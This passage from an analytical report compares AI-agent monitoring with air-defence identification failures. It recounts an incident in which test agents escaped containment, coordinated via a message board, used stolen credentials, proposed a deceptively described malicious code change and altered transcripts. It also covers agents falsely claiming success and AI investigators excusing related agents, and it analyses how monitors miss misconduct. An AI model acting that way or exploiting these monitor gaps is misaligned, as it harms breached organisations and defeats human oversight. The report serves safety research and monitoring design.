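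The July decision looks more like a mistaken diagnosis. Responders treated the problem as a compromised server, so they repaired the server and resumed the tests. That would have been reasonable for a single software flaw, but agents looking for any way out could look for another. The June responders had already found the message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it at the time or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Similarly, the previous watch on the Gettysburg knew that the IFF was unreliable, but the new watch did not.

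### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what its models could do without them. These included classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, the standard instructions that tell agents to stay within bounds, and auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before the agent takes them. OpenAI had mainly monitored the reasoning of its employees' coding agents and was not monitoring agents' reasoning in these tests, so the June and July alerts came from conventional security and systems monitoring.

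The company claims that its product safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. As evidence for the classifiers, it says they would have flagged the models' high-risk output on ExploitGym. But ExploitGym tasks require hacking, so the classifiers would presumably have flagged honest attempts too. They could have prevented the test from running, but that is little evidence that they could tell a rogue agent from an obedient one.

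The evidence for auto-review is more relevant. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. OpenAI does not report how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions auto-review would also have flagged. Auto-review can block an action or ask the user to confirm it, but asking would have helped only if the user refused. Staff who thought on 27 June that the run could continue might well have confirmed the action.

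OpenAI also found that its usual instructions and software set-up could cut agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 99%. This would prevent misconduct rather than detect it. If the number of agents on the message board had fallen by the same proportion, fewer than 12 of the 1,200 would have remained.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company had improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the same incident is an easy test. The extra warning also might not have helped, since the conventional tool had already raised an alert two weeks before the breach.

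### The analysts who took the suspects' side

After the incident, METR used AI models as investigators. Its team of three, including a contractor from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the length of the transcripts to 10,000 novels. The team gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Part of the record was unreliable because agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

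METR found that its AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were investigating. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a false description that made it look innocent. The first analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which was the message board where the other agents were taking part in the same attack.

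Anthropic's auto mode made a similar mistake when it wrongly treated a user's words as consent, and so did the monitors in *PreAct-Bench* that trusted official-looking procedures. In all three cases, the model could see what the agent was doing but misjudged whether the agent had permission. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may be especially prone to this mistake, because it reads the agent's excuses as well as its actions.

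The analysts also made more ordinary errors. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no person could have read that much in six days. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor, half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Albergotti. METR's researchers tried to check the analysts' work by hand, but the messages were hard to understand without a lot of context, so the researchers often had to accept the analysts' conclusions.

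### Do models go easy on similar models?

GPT-5.6 Sol was investigating agents that ran on the same model or a closely related one. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worried that because GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with the other agents during the attack, it might also mislead investigators on their behalf. METR found no specific case of an analyst lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

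This is weak evidence that models favour agents from their own company. METR did not compare GPT-5.6 Sol with an analyst from another company, or have it analyse another company's agents in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol might be just as charitable to any agent whose reasoning it reads. To test this, researchers could give the same transcripts to models from several companies and see whether each model excuses its own company's agents more often than the other models do.

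There is better evidence that AI judges can be too generous to agents of any kind. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", in which an agent says it has finished a job when the records show it hasn't. For example, an agent might tell a customer a refund is on its way when it never issued one. The main data set had 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) ended with a false claim of success.

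Advani asked five AI models from four companies to judge a sample of these runs, using five prompts. Advani scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. The best combination of judge and prompt scored 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Giving the judges a full description of what the agent had to achieve did not help.

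A much simpler classifier, trained on examples to pick out words and word pairs that tend to appear in false successes, scored about 0.83 on tasks it was not trained on. The judges tended to accept confident language as evidence that the work was done, while the classifier had learned to treat it as a possible warning. On the Vincennes, the air-warfare adviser likewise passed on a confident report that his own console contradicted.

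Advani also compared how many false successes each method would catch if it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs. The classifier caught 72%, and half of its alerts were false alarms. The best judge caught 13%, and 42% of its alerts were false alarms. The catch rates are not directly comparable, because these figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could therefore have caught only about 21% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of its runs.

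A fairer comparison applies the judge's error rates to the classifier's mix of runs. On that mix, the judge would catch about 14% of false successes, so the classifier would keep its large lead. Only about one in ten of the judge's alerts would be correct, compared with one in two of the classifier's.

The classifier does poorly on kinds of work it wasn't trained on. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, hardly better than the best judge, because it had learned the vocabulary of one kind of job. A developer would need labelled examples from each new kind of work, and Advani found that 50 to 100 of each type recovered much of the loss. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well behind the best models of late 2026, so current models may do better.

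### Misses and false alarms in AutoMonitor-Bench

Yang and colleagues tested monitors on a wider range of misconduct, including breaking safety rules, giving in to a user's wrong suggestion, and satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70% across their 22 models. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, though the correlation between the two rates was moderate (−0.54).

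The published results are more detailed for four of the models, all of which are now old. The table compares these models' plain verdicts with the verdicts they gave when required to quote evidence.

| Monitor | Misses, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
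| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

When the monitors had to quote evidence, all four missed less misconduct, but three of them raised more false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that the requirement encouraged monitors to read too much into whatever they could quote. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the likelihood ratio of an alert fell from 2.4 to 1.6, so an alert with quotations was weaker evidence of misconduct than one without.

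These false-alarm rates are probably much higher than the same monitors would have in everyday use. Many of the benchmark's harmless answers were responses to prompts containing a temptation to misbehave, such as a promised bonus or a hint that the user wanted a particular wrong answer, so the monitor's input included suspicious material even when the model had behaved well.

Training a monitor on known misconduct helped only with similar cases. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code. The training cut its miss rate on insecure code from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But the trained model missed 86% of the coding cases in which a model had gamed the task, more than before the training. Narrow criteria, like those the British inquiry wanted for Patriot, work well when defenders have a reliable list of threats, which AI developers do not yet have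 for rogue agents.

### When ordinary agents look like attackers

The security company Sophos has examined false alarms in real use. Its software watches customers' Windows computers for behaviour typical of hackers and automatically blocks some of it. *When AI agents look like attackers*, which Sophos published in July 2026, describes a week of alerts that coding agents set off in June. Measured by the number of computers affected, 56% of the blocks came from rules against stealing credentials and 29% from rules against running suspicious commands or programs. These are shares of the alerts, so they do not show how often a coding agent triggers one.

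In one case, Claude Code was using an add-on that let it operate a web browser. Sophos blocked the add-on because it decrypted data saved in the browser, as password-stealing malware does. Sophos considers the agent's purpose almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule should have fired. In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a Windows tool that attackers also use for downloads. When Sophos blocked that tool, Codex tried several variations and then switched to another tool.

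Switching methods after a block used to be a good sign that a person was directing an attack, because simple programs don't do it. Suppose a rule fires in a given week on half of the computers under attack and on one in 10,000 of the others. An alert then has a likelihood ratio of 5,000. If coding agents raise the rate on the other computers to one in 100, the ratio falls to 50, even though the rule catches as many attacks as before. Sophos says the change is still small but growing.

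The same persistence contributed to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board. An agent that keeps trying to escape a test can look like Codex repeatedly trying to install Python until someone checks what each agent was allowed to do.

Sometimes even that check is not enough. Sophos also saw Cursor, another coding agent, try to add a script to the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup. Malware often does this to survive a restart, but so do many legitimate programs. The script's name suggested it belonged to an application called EZConvert. Sophos blocked the attempt but did not have the script's contents, so it could not tell whether the alarm was false.

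## Where does the comparison with air defence break down?

Sophos knew that Cursor had tried to add the startup script, but still could not tell whether the script was harmful. An air defence crew that knew where an aircraft came from could usually tell whether it was hostile, because aircraft rarely change sides. A rogue agent, however, often belongs to the organisation watching it. AI monitoring is also harder than air defence because AI models share blind spots and people disagree over what counts as rogue. But it is easier in other ways, because developers can undo most of their mistakes and can record and test far more cases than an air force can.

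### Identity and intent

Mode 5, the current military IFF standard, is very good at recognising friends. European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) reports that Mode 5 codes change every few seconds, whereas Mode 4's changed once a day, and that Mode 5's encrypted replies include the aircraft's identity and position. A random delay before each reply prevents replies from aircraft flying close together from overlapping.

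A valid Mode 5 reply is usually enough to identify an aircraft as friendly, even though it doesn't show what the pilot intends, because an enemy shouldn't have the codes. Suppose that 95% of friendly aircraft send a valid reply and that one enemy in 1,000 manages to fake one. A valid reply then cuts the odds that an aircraft is hostile by a factor of 950. An agent's credentials could be just as hard to forge and still be no help in detecting misconduct. If 99% of well-behaved agents and 99% of rogue agents have valid credentials, the likelihood ratio is 1, so valid credentials don't change the odds that an agent is rogue.

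An AI monitor's usual suspect is a trusted insider, which air defenders rarely have to deal with. Their closest parallel is a hijacked airliner, a legitimate aircraft that has become a threat. *Intercepts & Shoot Downs* (Costin, 2009) describes how many countries send fighters to follow aircraft they suspect have been hijacked, and how the attacks of 11 September 2001 forced governments to consider shooting one down with its passengers aboard.

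Better identification of agents would still help. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as one user's chat session. The ID would combine a unique identifier with information such as who runs the system, its test results and any earlier incidents. Identifying the model alone isn't enough. As *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out, two agents from the same release share a hash, a fingerprint computed from the model's weights. The hash identifies a kind of agent, much as "F-14" identifies a kind of aircraft. One agent may misbehave because of its instructions, an attacker or a malfunction while the other works normally.

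Chan and colleagues call an ID verifiable if nobody can alter it in transit, forge its author's name or attach it to a different instance. Digital signatures and similar methods can provide much of this, but the information in a verified ID may still be wrong. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, which describes the model's testing and risks. Where verification is weak, an attacker's agent could pose as somebody else's and get an innocent user accused, so Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to rely on IDs alone.

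*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a project by NIST, the US standards institute, on how organisations could identify their agents, authenticate them (check that they are what they claim to be) and authorise them (decide what they may do). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). One of the paper's questions was how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. Even a good answer would give a monitor only the agent's stated intent, which a rogue agent could misreport. The project will also start with agents inside organisations and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the closest parallel with IFF.

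Many agents don't even have a reliable identity. NIST's follow-up post, *Back to the Future*, explains that an API key, a code that lets a program use an online service, doesn't prove who is using it, because anyone who obtains the key can use it. People also lend agents their own passwords, which makes it hard to establish later whether the person or the agent did something. Giving each agent its own credentials would fix this. Narrow permissions would limit the damage an agent could do, but it could still misuse the access its job requires.

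If a monitor can learn from an ID who runs an agent and what the agent may do, it can compare the agent's behaviour with its permissions, as air defenders compare a track with the routes that planners assign to friendly aircraft. A missing ID is also easier to deal with than a missing IFF reply. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could limit how fast an agent without an ID can make requests, while still serving it. A missile battery has no similarly mild option for an aircraft that doesn't answer. But these schemes were still at an early stage in late 2025, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) it was too early to judge whether they would work at scale.

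### Mistakes that developers can undo

The biggest advantage AI monitoring has over air defence is that a developer can usually restart an agent paused by mistake. The developer can therefore pause an agent on much weaker evidence than an air defence crew would need to shoot down an aircraft.

The advantage is smaller when the agent is doing something urgent. Booth and colleagues list agents that take security actions among the uses NIST might study. One of these agents might respond to ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays, by disabling accounts and disconnecting hundreds of computers. A monitor could easily mistake this for an attack. If the monitor pauses the agent for half an hour while the ransomware spreads to ten computers a minute, the organisation loses 300 more computers, and restarting the agent doesn't bring them back.

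Suppose each computer costs $1,000 to restore, so the wrongful pause does $300,000 of damage. Suppose also that the agent would do $1 million of damage if it were rogue. By the formula used for the Vincennes, a pause is worthwhile only if the chance that the agent is rogue exceeds 300,000 ÷ 1,300,000, or about 23%. For an ordinary coding agent with the same potential for damage, whose pause wastes $50 of work, the threshold is 0.005%. A developer who used one threshold for both would either pause the security agent too readily or let the coding agent run too long.

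A false alarm can also lead the agent itself to do harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) is about agents that damage correct work after someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. A monitor may create this risk if it tells the agent what it supposedly did wrong, but not if it silently pauses the agent.

Stopping one agent may not stop the harm if it has already started other agents. Chan and colleagues propose that each agent's ID should link to the agents it created and to the one that created it, so that investigators can find the rest.

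### Records and tests

Field tests of combat identification are slow. In the 2013 exercise on Mode 5, aircraft flew 272 sorties in two weeks, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. The Aegis system could not come online at first because the published instructions for starting its interrogator were wrong. Some other systems couldn't pass on Mode 5 data, so analysts had to reconstruct tracks afterwards. Even 272 sorties with no misidentifications would be consistent with a true error rate of 1.1%, more than 200 times the rate per sortie at which Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

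Developers can record agents' work in much greater volume than militaries can record air defence engagements. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analyses 1,794 runs by coding agents, totalling more than 63,000 steps. Labelling them all by hand would have cost too much, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed each complete run and decided the final labels.

Computer-based tests can also show how well people and models read these records. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares the step where a reader thinks a run went wrong with changes in the agent's chance of success. Claude Opus 5.5 read 30 failed runs and ten successful ones included as decoys. It flagged none of the decoys. In the failed runs, it placed only one label in the decisive part, 15 too late and three too early, and it found no mistake in the other 11. A person with a software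 background also avoided flagging successful runs, but put most labels where the agent's chance of success had already fallen or wasn't changing.

These were ordinary failures, but a reviewer looking for the moment an agent went rogue could easily make the same mistake and pick a step that is too late. Investigators of a shootdown can't check their judgement in a comparable way. They can simulate Flight 655's last minutes, but they can't put the same crew back in the same battle to find out which report made the captain fire.

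This abundance of records helps more with false alarms than with misses. A developer can collect enough harmless runs to check even a very low false-alarm rate, but real rogue runs are rare, so estimates of the miss rate depend mostly on staged ones. Agents can also alter the records, as METR found in the Hugging Face investigation. And a monitored model may learn what its monitor looks for, which would make earlier estimates of the miss rate too low.

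### Shared blind spots

A monitor may run on the same model as the agent it watches, whereas a radar isn't built from the same parts as the aircraft it tracks. There is only weak evidence that models judge related models more leniently, but a monitor may also fail because it has the same gaps in its knowledge as the agent. Two monitors reviewing the same run can share gaps too, which makes the second less useful than it seems.

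Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of rogue runs. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If they always miss the same runs, both miss 10%, and the second monitor catches nothing extra. Between these extremes, with a miss rate of *m* for each monitor and a correlation of *r* between their misses:

share missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

The table gives the results for a 10% miss rate. The last column shows how many shared misses to expect if a developer plants 200 rogue runs as a test.

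| Correlation | Missed by both | Shared misses in 200 planted runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 |
| 0.16 | 2.4% | 5 |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 9 |
| 0.60 | 6.4% | 13 |
| 1 | 10% | 20 |

The three middle correlations come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

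Kohli converted the average correlation into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *k* = 9 models and *r* = 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel got 72.0% of the questions right, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Judging sentences is very different from judging an agent's run, so 0.39 is only a rough guide to how often two monitors would miss the same misconduct.

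Using models from different companies reduces shared errors somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the same multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more accurate. If this trend continues, each monitor will miss less as models improve, but two monitors may have a larger share of their misses in common.

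Confirmation by a second monitor is also less useful when both monitors make the same mistakes. The earlier estimate that one in seven alerts would be correct with StepShield's two monitors combined assumed that their errors were independent. If the GPT-4.1-mini monitor repeated every false alarm from the o4-mini monitor, only about one alert in 100 would be correct.

An air defence crew can also use very different kinds of evidence, such as an IFF reply or a pilot's view of the aircraft. A second AI model reading the same transcript is more like the second Patriot battery that reported the same false missile in 2003.

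### What counts as rogue?

After a shootdown, investigators can establish whose aircraft it was. No equivalent fact settles whether an agent was rogue, because that depends on what its operators had forbidden or would have refused. If a user asks an agent to free up disk space and it deletes old backups, the agent may have obeyed, misunderstood or gone too far, and the user may never have thought about the backups.

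People agree fairly well when the question is simple. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators labelled each action by a computer-using agent as aligned or as one of three kinds of misaligned action. Their agreement score was 0.84, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. An earlier annotator had removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on empty space.

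Finer distinctions cause more disagreement. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students with experience in agent safety labelled 50 unsafe runs. Their answers matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time on where the risk came from and on what harm it could do, but only 67.3% of the time on how the agent had failed. Some cases have no single right answer. *AURA-Eval* (2026) omits four cases from its benchmark because the user's request was unclear, and four more because several labels for the agent's action or thought were defensible.

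Even rare labelling errors can ruin a test when rogue runs are rarer still. Suppose that ten of 10,000 runs are rogue, and that reviewers recognise all ten but also label 0.5% of the harmless runs rogue. The test set then contains about 60 runs labelled rogue, 50 of them harmless. A perfect monitor would flag only the real ten and appear to miss 83% of the misconduct, while a monitor that made the same mistakes as the reviewers would appear to miss none. This is a particular danger when an AI model has drafted the labels and the monitor runs on the same model.

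## Which remedies worked, and what do they imply for AI monitoring?

Armed forces changed their equipment, procedures and training after these shootdowns, but they rarely measured whether the changes prevented further ones. Shootdowns are so rare that several years without one is weak evidence that a fix worked. The best evidence comes from Patriot, because the Army kept testing it with crews. Those crews kept making similar mistakes. OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident are only months old, and its agents have already reached the internet without permission again.

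### More control and harder training for operators

After the Tornado's loss, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby to prevent automatic launches. This safeguard failed when an order to ready the launchers also allowed the system to fire. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It also prevents automatic launches, but operators can now ready a launcher without agreeing to fire, because they must explicitly consent to each engagement.

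That might have saved the F/A-18, if the tactical director meant only to prepare to fire, but not the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down chose to fire.

The Army also tried moving the decision to a larger team. It set up a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, and tested it with software meant to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley, whose team took part in the evaluation, reported that friendly-fire errors, dropped tracks and lost network connections were still far too frequent.

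The test could not show how much the new software helped, because the crews had not learned to use it properly. Any mistake could have come from the software, the training or both. The organisers also rewrote some events to suit the crews' abilities, which hid the problem. An AI developer would have the same difficulty testing a new monitor with reviewers who had never seen its typical errors.

Patriot crews now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to query the system about how it has classified a track. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But in 2017 he reported that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still changed jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

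Hawley's team had tested a way to improve training in a trial with the Army's air defence school. Experts coached members of an operational unit through increasingly difficult practice. The results were positive, and units could afterwards obtain the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method.

Army rules help explain why. If a test found a fault in the equipment, the programme manager had to produce a plan for fixing it. If it found a fault in the training, the evaluator could tell the commands responsible, but those commands didn't have to respond. An AI company could easily do the same by assigning engineers to fix the monitor's bugs but nobody to correct the reviewers' mistakes.

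The AI counterpart is to require a reviewer's consent before a shutdown and to train reviewers on cases the monitor got wrong. The training should include misses as well as false alarms, because in Skitka's experiment, explaining automation bias helped people catch the automation's wrong instructions but not its misses. Training takes reviewers' time. Waiting for consent gives a rogue agent longer to act, so consent suits shutdowns better than pauses.

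### A second source of evidence

In 2003, a second battery agreed with the mistaken identification of the first F/A-18, which only reinforced the error. Flight data saved the second F/A-18. The remedy is therefore to find evidence that would probably look different if the first verdict were wrong.

Independent evidence about an AI agent could be a network log, a record of its permissions or a call to the person who assigned the task. A second model reading the same transcript provides less, because it sees the same excuses. The server name in Hugging Face's records was good evidence of who had attacked the company, because it did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the agents' reasoning.

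OpenAI's newer monitors use more than one kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how classifiers first inspect a model's internal activity each time it generates a token (a word or part of a word). The classifiers pass suspicious cases to more expensive AI investigators, which read the agent's actions and any available reasoning. The two stages may well make different mistakes, but the company gives no figure for how often both fail on the same run.

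A chain like this saves computing power. Suppose the first stage uses 1% as much computing power as the run it monitors and flags 1% of runs, and the second stage uses as much as the run itself. Monitoring then adds 2% on average, compared with 100% if the second stage read every run. OpenAI estimates that its own overhead is much higher, at roughly 20% of the computing power the monitored models use, though this varies widely between tasks.

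Adding a second source also means choosing between fewer misses and fewer false alarms. Suppose each of two independent monitors catches 90% of rogue runs and flags 1% of harmless ones. If one alert is enough to flag a run, the pair catches 99% of rogue runs but flags about 2% of harmless ones. If both must agree, the pair flags 0.01% of harmless runs but catches 81% of rogue ones.

### Showing when the monitor is broken

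Navy officials told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the Gettysburg shootdown, and that its combat training organisation had started 15 initiatives. They gave no figures on whether crews now misidentify fewer aircraft.

These repairs should make IFF failures rarer. But the Gettysburg's new watch also didn't know that the ship's IFF was failing, and a software fix won't help the next crew learn of a different fault. For that, sailors need a reliable handover between watches, or a display that shows the IFF's condition.

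An AI monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. If it stops reading some runs, those runs produce no alerts, so a reviewer can't tell them from runs the monitor has cleared. The reviewer's screen should therefore label them "not checked". A general warning that the monitor is having trouble would probably help less, like the one Bryant and Smith's participants received about their outdated map.

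A developer also has to detect the fault. OpenAI plans to use automated probers that regularly test whether its controls are working. Suppose a prober sends the monitor a known bad run every ten minutes, and a working monitor flags 95% of these runs. A single miss is weak evidence of a fault, but a working monitor would miss three in a row only 0.05³ = 0.0125% of the time, or about once every two months at 144 tests a day. If the developer treated three straight misses as a fault, it would detect a complete failure within about half an hour.

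The main cost comes after a fault appears. Someone has to hold the unchecked runs or have them read later, which delays legitimate work.

### Planting known cases

Airport X-ray systems can add an image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, then tell the screener whether they spotted it. This gives screeners practice at finding rare targets and gives their managers a count of misses.

The count is the more certain benefit, because researchers have found the low-prevalence effect hard to reduce. If a developer keeps planting the same few kinds of misconduct, reviewers may become good at recognising only those kinds.

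OpenAI and Anthropic already use staged misconduct to test their monitors. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, examined what the two companies had published about monitoring that happens after an agent acts. GovAI knew of no other developers that had published anything about such monitoring of their internal agents. GovAI found that Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged staged attacks, but not how often those attacks reached a human reviewer, even though later filters could discard them.

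A monitor's detection rate could be much higher than the whole system's. If a monitor flags 90% of staged attacks, a later filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 70% of the attacks they receive, the system catches about 50% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). A developer that published only the monitor's rate would seem to miss 10% of attacks when its system missed about half.

GovAI recommends that companies report the share of attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, the delay before detection, and the share of each kind of traffic they monitor. These figures would show which part of the system needs work. Anthropic's study with swapped permission prompts shows the value of testing people as well as software.

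Planted cases take up reviewers' time. If a reviewer handles 20 cases a day and one in ten is planted, the reviewer needs 50 working days to see 100 planted cases. If the reviewer misses ten of the 100, the true miss rate could still be from about 5% to 18%. Pooling ten reviewers' results gives the same precision in five days, but it can hide one reviewer who misses far more than the others.

Reviewers might also dismiss a real attack as another test. To guard against this, the developer should have them respond to every case as if it were real, and tell them only afterwards which cases were planted.

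### Pausing first, and deciding who can restart

A pause helps only if someone has the authority to order it and uses the time to check. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set out who must decide and how quickly.

Under OpenAI's new procedure, the monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also developing software that could find and stop every run of a given kind, and a way to end an evaluation if the paged staff don't respond.

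This means that a run that triggers a severe alert should now stop when staff are unsure, and continue only if someone can clear it. After the alert about ExploitGym in June, the run continued by default, and someone would have had to decide to stop it.

In the second intrusion, on 19 July, the cybersecurity tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, according to OpenAI. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets. Responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. If the alert had paged staff immediately and they had paused the runs at 12:33, the pause would have come more than two hours before the time the agents read the secrets.

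But that depends on the alert counting as severe and on staff knowing which runs to pause. Staff connected the alert to the hacking test only later. Software for stopping many runs at once would help, but responders who don't know which runs are involved may have to stop a lot of harmless work too.

The rule might not have changed the outcome in June, when the scan was real but staff let the run continue. If "false positive" can also mean "real but acceptable", staff could make the same mistake under the new rule. OpenAI could prevent this by requiring the run's owner to show that someone had authorised the activity.

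If the system takes 30 minutes to notify staff and they take another 30 to decide, an agent that acts every five seconds can take 720 actions before they pause it. This one-hour delay would probably have been short enough in July, since OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. But it would be far too long if an agent needed only one action to do serious damage.

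Restarting a run needs as much care as stopping one, as OpenAI's quick return to testing in July showed. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The person approving a restart should also have to read the earlier alerts about that run, because in July OpenAI had the information it needed, but the right people didn't have it.

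As part of its wider response, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that by late September the company had monitors on all its training runs and had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing power away from training (summarised in *Media Monitor*, 2026).

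OpenAI had also just disclosed that agents had again reached the internet without permission, the first such incident since it took preventive measures. It again paused training of its latest models. The incident shows that OpenAI's containment was still imperfect, but it is weaker evidence about how well the pause rule works. To judge the rule, outsiders would need to know how long the agents ran before an alert and how long staff then took to stop them.

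### Changing the mode when conditions change

If automatic mode suits a mass missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, commanders should change the mode when the threat changes. Hawley adds that crews should learn from experience when they can trust the system.

Patriot's record shows how hard that is. Its automatic mode stayed in use after the war against Iraq's Scuds that had justified it, and the restrictions on its authority to fire remained after the invasion that had prompted them.

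OpenAI has made one change of this kind in advance. It already required its new monitoring when its more capable models used tools in training and evaluations. On 7 August, it decided that Astra, a model then in development, might have critical hacking abilities. It then extended the requirement to all other uses of Astra with tools, before any reported incident involving such use.

The ExploitGym tests, by contrast, ran with several safeguards turned off and no monitoring of the agents' reasoning. A developer could require any team that turns off one safeguard to strengthen another. Other good reasons to tighten monitoring include a new model, much longer tasks or a fault in the monitor.

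Stricter monitoring causes more false alarms and slows work, so developers also need a rule for relaxing it. When they tighten monitoring, they could set a review date and state what evidence would justify returning to the earlier level.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The table shows the best support for using each remedy with AI monitors. "Field" means evidence from real operations, and "analogy" means the case relies mainly on similarity to another job.

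| Remedy | Best support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train reviewers on the monitor's mistakes | Experiment | Similar errors continued in later Patriot tests |
| Require consent before a shutdown | Analogy | No measured results for Weapon Safe |
| Look for independent evidence | Field | One aircraft saved, according to unnamed sources |
| Show when the monitor is faulty | Experiment | Researchers tested displays for rifle aids |
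| Plant cases to measure misses | Experiment | Planted cases may be easier than real ones |
| Plant cases to keep reviewers alert | Analogy | Practice on common targets may not carry over to rare ones |
| Pause until someone has checked | Field | Reconstructed from the timings of one incident |
| Change the mode with conditions | Analogy | Old modes can outlast the reason for them |

### A million runs a day

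An example shows how these remedies affect one another. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a day, of which 100 are rogue. Two monitors screen every run, and an alert reaches a reviewer only if both flag it. Each monitor catches 90% of rogue runs and flags 1% of harmless ones, close to what StepShield's o4-mini monitor achieved on the main test. Ten reviewers can each read 20 alerts a day, and they recognise 90% of the rogue runs they read.

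The first monitor flags 90 rogue runs and 9,999 harmless ones, so 0.9% of its alerts are correct, and the developer would need 505 reviewers to read them all. If the second monitor's errors are independent of the first's, it keeps 81 of the rogue runs and 100 of the harmless ones. The ten reviewers can just manage the remaining 181 alerts, 45% of which are correct. They find 73 rogue runs. Of the other 27, the first monitor misses ten, the second misses nine and the reviewers dismiss eight.

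If the monitors tend to make the same mistakes, the earlier formula for shared misses also gives their shared false alarms, with each monitor's false-alarm rate in place of its miss rate.

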